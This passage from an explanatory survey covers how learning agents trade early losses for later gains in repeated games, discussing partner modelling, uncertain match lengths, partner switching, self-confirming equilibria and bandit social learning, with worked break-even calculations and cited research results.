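points per round, less an amount that can be as small as we like. With 10 actions this is 0.32 points per round, and with many actions it approaches 0.5. The match has no end, so Alice does not fail for lack of episodes.

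The theorem rules out a guarantee of success against every open-ended partner, but an agent with a good prior could still do well on average against the partners it is likely to meet. Bob's strategy is tailored to Alice's algorithm, and few real partners would know so much about her or want to frustrate her. The theorem also allows Bob to use strategies that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could succeed against every computable, open-ended partner.

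They suggest Alice should instead assume that Bob has a reason to adapt. One proposal is that Bob uses the simplest of the strategies that are best given his beliefs about Alice. If he is sure she will always play her first action, grim trigger is needlessly complicated, because always playing the matching action earns just as much. If he thinks she is equally likely to stick to either action, it makes sense for him to adapt to what she does.

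The other proposal limits how many levels of reasoning Bob uses. Players at the lowest level ignore what others do. Players at the next level adapt to those lowest-level players, and players at higher levels adapt to players who adapt. This limit would still allow complex learning, but might exclude a Bob whose delays are not a best reply to any plausible Alice. Loftin and Oliehoek do not offer an algorithm with a guarantee under either assumption.

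### Partners who learn between episodes

A partner who is learning changes even if the agent does nothing to offend it, because it learns from the agent's early moves. In *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021) train an agent to account for this.

In their experiments, both players start with a policy and update it after each of several batches of games. The agent does not know its partner's starting policy. Their method, Meta-MAPG, adjusts the agent's own starting policy to maximise its reward across all the updates. The adjustment accounts for how the agent's policy affects its present rewards, its own later learning and the partner's later learning. An earlier method, Meta-PG, leaves out the effect on the partner's learning, and so treats the partner's future behaviour as outside the agent's influence.

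In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with the rival methods defected immediately and earned more at first, but their partners soon learned to defect too. The Meta-MAPG agent started by cooperating, then took advantage of its partner while the partner was still trying to cooperate. Its total reward was 13.77, compared with 6.13 for Meta-PG. With partners unlike those in training, the totals were 11.12 for Meta-MAPG and 7.60 for Meta-PG.

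In rock-paper-scissors, the rival agents won early, and their opponents quickly moved towards playing each action a third of the time, which nobody can exploit. The Meta-MAPG agent lost slightly in the first two batches and won much more in the later ones.

Much of this early sacrifice is probably investment, though it looks like exploration. It is like swerving in Chicken to make the partner swerve later. Meta-PG also trains the agent to adapt to an unknown partner, but it ignores the agent's influence on what the partner learns. Kim and colleagues varied the number of games between updates and found that a partner was harder to influence when each update used fewer games. They did not vary the number of updates, so the experiments do not show how long a match must be for later gains to exceed the early losses.

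Influencing the partner mattered much less when the players had the same goal. In one task, two agents controlled the front and back legs of a simulated running robot and shared a reward. Meta-MAPG did about as well as Meta-PG, because the partner was already learning to do what helped them both.

When both players learn, it is also hard to tell whether the agent has improved. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, separated the two players' contributions by pairing each trained agent with its partner as it was before training. They compared MAPPO, a standard hand-designed method, with Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search in single-player games.

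Training with Disco103 raised a team's return by 1.07 in a navigation task. But when the trained agent played with the original, untrained partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before training. The team's improvement came from the partner's learning and from habits that worked only for that pair. An agent that judged its early moves by the team's later success could easily mistake its partner's progress for its own.

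Luo and Li also compared partners that learned from games with the agent to partners that learned just as actively from a separate copy of the environment. In a flocking task where one robot shelters another from the wind, Disco103 averaged a return of 0.31 over training when the partner learned from their joint play, and −0.44 when it learned separately. In long training runs on the navigation task, however, agents whose partners had learned separately later completed the task with unfamiliar partners 56 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for agents whose partners had adapted to them.

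The length of training also changed which method looked better. After about 131,000 steps of navigation, Disco103's team return was 1.10 below MAPPO's, but after eight times as many steps it was 0.09 above. This small lead is uncertain, as it fell just short of the usual significance threshold in one statistical test. MAPPO's teams also still completed the task more often, 95 per cent of the time against 68. These step counts cover training with a regular partner, not episodes with a new one, so they do not measure how many episodes a probe needs to make up for its losses.

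In Overcooked, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with the partner they had trained with and 3.0 with ten unfamiliar ones. Disco103 agents scored 2.8 with their training partner and 10.0 with the unfamiliar ones. Luo and Li present this as an advantage for Disco103, but before any training the agents averaged about 13 with the same unfamiliar partners. Training made both kinds of agent worse with unfamiliar partners, and MAPPO agents much more so. Teams that paired a trained MAPPO agent with an unfamiliar partner spent 28 per cent of their time colliding or blocking each other. Two of the unfamiliar partners were hand-written programs that could cook and deliver soup. Untrained MAPPO agents scored about 63 with these two, probably by staying out of the way, and trained ones scored 11.

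## When the number of episodes is uncertain or partners change

The break-even formula assumes that the agent knows N and plays the same partner throughout. But a poker opponent may leave the table at any time, and someone else may take the seat. For the simplest kind of probe, an uncertain ending hardly changes the calculation. A change of partner matters more, because it can make what the agent has learned useless.

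### Uncertain endings

As before, a probe in the first episode costs c and has a probability p of gaining g in every later episode, so it changes the agent's total by pg(N − 1) − c on average. This amount rises in a straight line with N, so an agent that is unsure of N can use its average, E[N], and the probe pays if

p g (E[N] − 1) > c.

Only the expected number of remaining episodes matters. The earlier probe gives up 2 points for a one-in-ten chance of gaining 1 point per episode, so it breaks even at 21 episodes. Suppose three matches in four last 5 episodes and the rest last 85, for an average of 25. The probe loses 1.6 points on average in a short match and gains 6.4 in a long one. Overall it gains 0.4 points, the same as in a match of 25 episodes. An agent that planned for the most likely length, 5 episodes, would wrongly decide not to probe.

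The average can be hard to estimate if it depends on rare long matches. If 99 matches in 100 last 5 episodes and one lasts 2,000, the average is again about 25. But after 50 matches, an agent has a 60 per cent chance of having seen no long one, and it would then estimate the average at 5.

The shortcut works only for a single probe in the first episode. The table shows the average change in the agent's total for three kinds of match, each averaging 25 episodes. The last column is for a slower test, which loses 0.2 points in each of the first ten episodes and reveals the partner's type only after the tenth. In a match of more than ten episodes, it loses 2 points altogether, the same as the single probe.

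| Length of the match | Probe in episode 1 | Same probe in episode 6 | Ten-episode test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25 episodes | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| 4 per cent chance of ending after each episode | +0.40 | +0.33 | −0.01 |
| 5 episodes (three in four) or 85 (one in four) | +0.40 | +1.48 | +0.63 |

The slow test does best when match lengths vary most, and the average length doesn't capture this variation. In a short match, the agent takes only the first few of the test's losses, while in a long match it has 75 episodes in which to use the result.

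The earlier advice to probe at once applies to matches of known length. When matches last either 5 or 85 episodes, the agent does much better to wait until episode 6, when it knows the match is a long one. If the match instead has a constant chance of ending after each episode, which is equivalent to discounting, the agent learns nothing about how much longer it will last by reaching episode 6, so it should probe immediately or not at all.

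The calculation also fails if the probe affects how long the match lasts. Suppose the agent earns 1 point per episode without probing and expects 24 more episodes. If the probe gives the partner a 5 per cent chance of leaving immediately, the probe's average gain of 0.4 points becomes a loss of about 0.9. When a match ends early, the agent loses its ordinary earnings as well as the extra points it hoped to gain.

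### Partner switching as a shorter budget

If a different partner takes over every ten episodes, a match of 100 episodes amounts to ten matches of ten. A probe that needs 21 episodes to make up for its initial loss will never do so, however long the agent keeps playing, because what the agent learned about a partner becomes useless when that partner leaves.

Random switching has a similar effect. Suppose that after each episode, the match continues with probability 0.99 and the partner stays with probability 0.9. What the agent has learned then stays useful for another episode with probability 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. For a one-off probe, this is equivalent to a match of 1/(1 − 0.891), or about 9, episodes with one partner, although the actual match lasts 100 on average.

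This assumes that the agent notices the switch. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that has been defecting against an always-cooperate partner will soon notice if a tit-for-tat player takes over, because the new partner retaliates in its second round. But if the agent has been cooperating with a tit-for-tat player and an always-cooperate partner takes over, the agent sees no change and misses the 2 extra points per round it could get by defecting. It would have to probe again to find out. Switching therefore creates a need for new probes and leaves less time for each probe's gains to make up for its losses.

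Ma and colleagues tested PACE, their method that rewards an agent in training for identifying its partner, in a version of the cooking game with an unannounced switch. The agent played five episodes with one partner and then five with another. PACE had trained only with partners who never changed, so the researchers added a rule for detecting a switch. The agent clears its memory and starts exploring again if its latest score falls below

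0.8 × (best score so far) + 0.2 × (worst score so far).

Clearing the memory matters because PACE averages over past episodes. If the agent kept its memory, five of the nine episodes in the average at the start of episode 10 would be from the old partner.

The agent succeeded 43.5 per cent of the time when its partner changed, compared with 55.3 per cent when its partner stayed the same. It had five episodes with each partner in both tests, so the difference measures how hard it was to notice the switch and recover from it. If the agent did as well as usual with the first partner, it succeeded only about 32 per cent of the time with the second. Two rival methods stayed at about 12 per cent, but they had hardly adapted to stable partners either.

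Some of the loss is unavoidable with a rule like this, because the agent must do badly in at least one episode before it reacts. If each score is simply success or failure, any failure after a success clears the memory, even if the partner is the same. An agent that has only failed so far cannot trigger the rule, because its latest score cannot fall below its worst. The rule also does not detect a new partner with whom the agent could do better than before.

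*Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* tested agents that had no rule for detecting a switch. In one game, both players try to pull the same lever out of five, and each partner pulls them in its own repeating order. In the other, a speaker sees which of five landmarks holds a reward and sends a message to a listener, who must choose the landmark. Each partner has its own code, so the agent has to learn what the messages mean. Agents earned 1 point for each success in 50 moves and scored about 35 with unfamiliar partners in both games. Agents that could not see their previous reward scored below the 10 points expected from random choice.

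The agents had trained with one partner per match. In the test, the partner changed every 50 moves in the lever game. In the speaker-listener game, where agents adapted more slowly, it changed after 50 and 200 moves alternately. The agents adapted to each new partner in both games, but in the speaker-listener game they took longer with later partners than with the first. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to associate an empty memory with a new partner. During the test, though, its memory still held the old partner's code. They propose adding a program that detects a change of partner and resets the memory.

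### Recognising a known type

An agent needs fewer episodes per partner if it already knows which types exist and how to play against each. *Towards a Fast Detection of Opponents in Repeated Stochastic Games* (Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers, 2017) studies an agent that plays a series of opponents from a population. Each opponent stays for a small, unknown number of games. The agent sees the opponent's moves but not its identity, and does not know when the opponent changes.

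The Bayes-Pepper algorithm does most of its learning offline, before play. It uses an existing learning method, Pepper, to find a good policy against each type, and records how well each policy does against every type. During play, it only has to work out which type it faces. After each game, it uses its reward to update its belief by Bayes' rule.

To see why this is quick, suppose two types of opponent are equally common, and the agent's current policy wins 80 per cent of games against one and 20 per cent against the other. Each win multiplies the odds in favour of the weaker type by four, so three wins in a row raise them to 64 to 1. An agent that had to learn an opponent's strategy from scratch could learn little in three games.

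Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers found that Bayes-Pepper detected opponents quickly and earned a higher average reward than Pepper alone. Some of this advantage presumably comes from the offline phase, since an agent using only Pepper has to learn during the match. Bayes-Pepper also depends on having met every opponent type in advance.

Bayes-Pepper builds on a framework called Bayesian policy reuse, which offers several rules for choosing a policy. Under one rule, the agent sets a target somewhat above the best average reward it expects under its current belief, then picks the policy most likely to reach that target. This favours policies that might do very well, so the agent doesn't just repeat the one with the best average. But the rule doesn't account for the number of games left, so the agent would take the same risks with one game left as with 20.

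Fast identification can make a later switch harder to notice. After ten straight wins, the odds in the example are about a million to one that the opponent is the weaker type. If the stronger type then takes over, the agent needs ten losses to return to even odds. It can avoid this delay by allowing for switches when it updates its belief. If a new random opponent arrives after 10 per cent of games, the agent should replace 10 per cent of its belief with the prior after every game. Two losses are then enough to make the stronger type more likely.

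### Strangers from the same population

After a switch, the agent can no longer use what it knew about the old partner as an individual. But if the new partner comes from the same population, the agent can still use what it learned about how people in that population tend to behave.

In 1993 Levine and Fudenberg studied what happens when everyone in a society learns in this way. Their model has a large population for each role in a game, such as buyers and sellers. Each person plays T times, against a randomly chosen stranger each time, and then leaves. Newcomers replace those who leave, so there are always people of every age. People see only the moves made in their own matches. They start with a prior that rules out no pattern of behaviour, update it by Bayes' rule, and choose moves to maximise their discounted lifetime reward.

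The horizon in this model is a person's lifetime, T. Although every match is with a new partner, a probe can be useful for the rest of that person's life because it provides information about the whole population. People rarely meet the same partner again, so they need not worry about how a partner will later react to a probe.

The researchers looked for *steady states*, in which the share of people using each strategy stays the same. Individuals keep learning, but newcomers replace experienced players as fast as others gain experience.

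### A wrong belief that nobody tests

A population can settle into a steady state in which people are wrong about what would happen if they behaved differently. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The beliefs may be wrong about situations that never arise. A Nash equilibrium is more demanding, because each player's strategy must be a best reply to what the others would actually do, including after moves the player never makes.

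Fudenberg and Levine's *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) gives an example called the Lightning Game, in which a person decides whether to commit a crime. Lightning strikes with the same small probability either way, but everyone grows up believing that it always strikes criminals. People who believe this commit no crimes, so they never see what happens to a criminal and never learn that their belief is false.

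With invented numbers, we can work out when someone would test the belief. Suppose a crime earns 1 point, a lightning strike takes away 10, and the true chance of a strike is 1 per cent for everyone. An honest person then averages −0.1 points per period, and a criminal 0.9. A newcomer is 95 per cent sure that lightning always strikes criminals, and otherwise puts the chance at 1 per cent. The newcomer therefore expects a crime to bring −8.5 points, about 8.4 fewer than staying honest. There is just under a 5 per cent chance that no lightning follows, in which case the newcomer would know that the belief is false and could gain 1 point in every later period. The test breaks even if there are 1 + 8.4/0.0495, or about 171, periods in total.

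A person with a discount factor of 0.9 values the future as if they had only ten periods left, so they will never test the belief, whether they live for 1,000 periods or forever. Testing means giving up reward to learn, which is worthwhile only if the person is patient enough to have a discount factor above about 0.994.

The theorem follows the same logic. As lifetimes grow without limit with the discount factor fixed, the steady states approach self-confirming equilibria. People eventually stop testing things that do not seem worth testing, and they spend most of their lives acting on what they know. If the discount factor then also approaches 1, the steady states approach Nash equilibria. In the Lightning Game, patient young people would try a few crimes, find that lightning strikes them no more often than anyone else, and drop the false belief and carry on committing crimes.

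### Positions that rarely come up

Even very patient players can keep a false belief about a situation they seldom face. *Superstition and Rational Learning* takes its main example from the Code of Hammurabi, under which a person accused of a crime had to jump into a river. The accuser took their house if they drowned, but was put to death if they survived.

In the game based on this law, a suspect decides whether to commit a crime. If there is a crime, an accuser decides whether to name the guilty person or to gain something by naming an innocent one. The river is equally likely to drown the guilty and the innocent, but accusers believe that it always spares the innocent, so they tell the truth. Truthful accusations deter crime because the real risk of drowning is high enough to make crime a bad choice. An accuser could discover that the river also drowns innocent people by making a false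 accusation, but accusers act only after a crime, and crimes are rare.

If a position comes up in only a fraction f of later episodes, the average gain per episode in the break-even formula falls from g to fg. The probe that breaks even at 21 episodes would need 2,001 if its result were useful only once in 100 episodes. More patience does not necessarily solve the problem, because experienced suspects commit fewer and fewer crimes, so f falls towards zero.

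Fudenberg and Levine (2009) illustrate the difference with a simple calculation in *Learning and Equilibrium*. Suppose every player who gets to move in period t experiments with probability 1/t. A player who moves in every game makes about 7.5 experiments on average in the first 1,000 periods and about 14.4 in the first million, and the number grows without limit. A player who moves only when someone else has experimented will experiment in period t with probability 1/t × 1/t = 1/t², and so makes fewer than 1.7 experiments on average however long the game continues.

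The 2003 paper proves that, in a class of games where each player moves at most once and has no ties between different moves, a false belief can persist if it concerns events at least two deviations away from normal play. This does not contradict the 1993 theorem, because the no-crime outcome in the river game is still a Nash equilibrium. The result depends on players experimenting only when they expect to benefit. If they also made random mistakes at a fixed rate, accusers would keep getting chances to act and would sometimes accuse the innocent by accident, and so would eventually learn the truth.

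### When everyone shares what they learn

In these models each person learns alone. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, prove that even when people share their observations, a little exploration by each typically does not add up to enough for all. Their examples include shoppers who read each other's reviews and people who share their experiences with an AI tool.

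In their model, agents arrive one after another, and each makes m choices between two machines before leaving. (The paper calls this sequence an episode, but here it is the agent's whole budget.) A machine pays 1 or 0 with a fixed, unknown probability. Every agent sees all earlier choices and payouts, and plays the Bayes-optimal policy for its own m choices. Each use of a machine costs the agent a small amount, but it can skip a turn for free. An agent may care about the sum of its payouts, the best one, the worst one, or any other measure that never falls when a payout rises.

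The main theorem covers any fixed m of at least 2, any *Beta* priors (a standard family of distributions for an unknown probability) that make one machine look better at first, and any measure that ignores the order of the payouts. If the cost of using a machine is small enough, then with positive probability the machine that looked worse is really better by at least a fixed margin, yet all the agents together try it no more than a fixed number of times. Average regret therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of agents. For m = 2, this also holds for measures that depend on payout order.

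The limit on the number of tries can be very low. If the machine that looks worse is equally likely to have any success rate from 0 to 1, and each agent has five choices, the theorem's limit is five tries in total, however many agents arrive.

This failure starts with bad luck. Suppose agents have learned that one machine pays out 60 per cent of the time. The other pays out 80 per cent of the time, but they don't know this, and it fails the first time it is tried. Their estimate of its success rate falls from 1/2 to 1/3. An agent with two choices could try it again, but a success would raise the estimate only to 1/2, so the agent would still prefer the familiar machine for its second choice. Since trying the other machine again wouldn't change that choice, the agent uses the familiar one both times. The next agent has the same evidence and number of choices, so it does the same.

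A longer budget makes the trap less likely, because an agent with more choices left could recover from more bad results. The table shows how many failures in a row at the start are certain to make agents abandon the better machine permanently in this example, and how often such a streak would occur.

| Choices per agent | Failures that end exploration | Chance of this run of failures |
|---|---|---|
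| 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.006% |

The true chance of failure may be higher, because agents may give up sooner and other unlucky sequences can have the same effect. The theorem's lower bound on the probability shrinks exponentially as m grows. Banihashem and colleagues don't establish how fast the actual probability falls, but they point out that even a tiny chance of permanent failure makes average regret grow in proportion to the number of agents.

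The group fails to explore because no agent counts the benefit to those who come later. If 1,000 agents have ten choices each, the group has 10,000 choices in total. A probe that breaks even at 21 choices is well worth making for the group, but no agent has enough choices to break even on its own.

One exception occurs when agents cannot skip turns and care only about their best payout. An agent that succeeds on its first choice then has nothing more to gain or lose. If it breaks ties at random, it will sometimes try the other machine, and the group eventually learns which is better. Banihashem and colleagues conclude that in most cases, however, someone outside the group must give agents a reason to explore.

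Sharing also removes a source of exploration found in the 1993 model. There, newcomers don't know about their predecessors' bad luck, so each generation starts with the original prior and, if patient enough, tests its beliefs again. When everyone inherits the full record, one unlucky run at the start can discourage every later agent from exploring.
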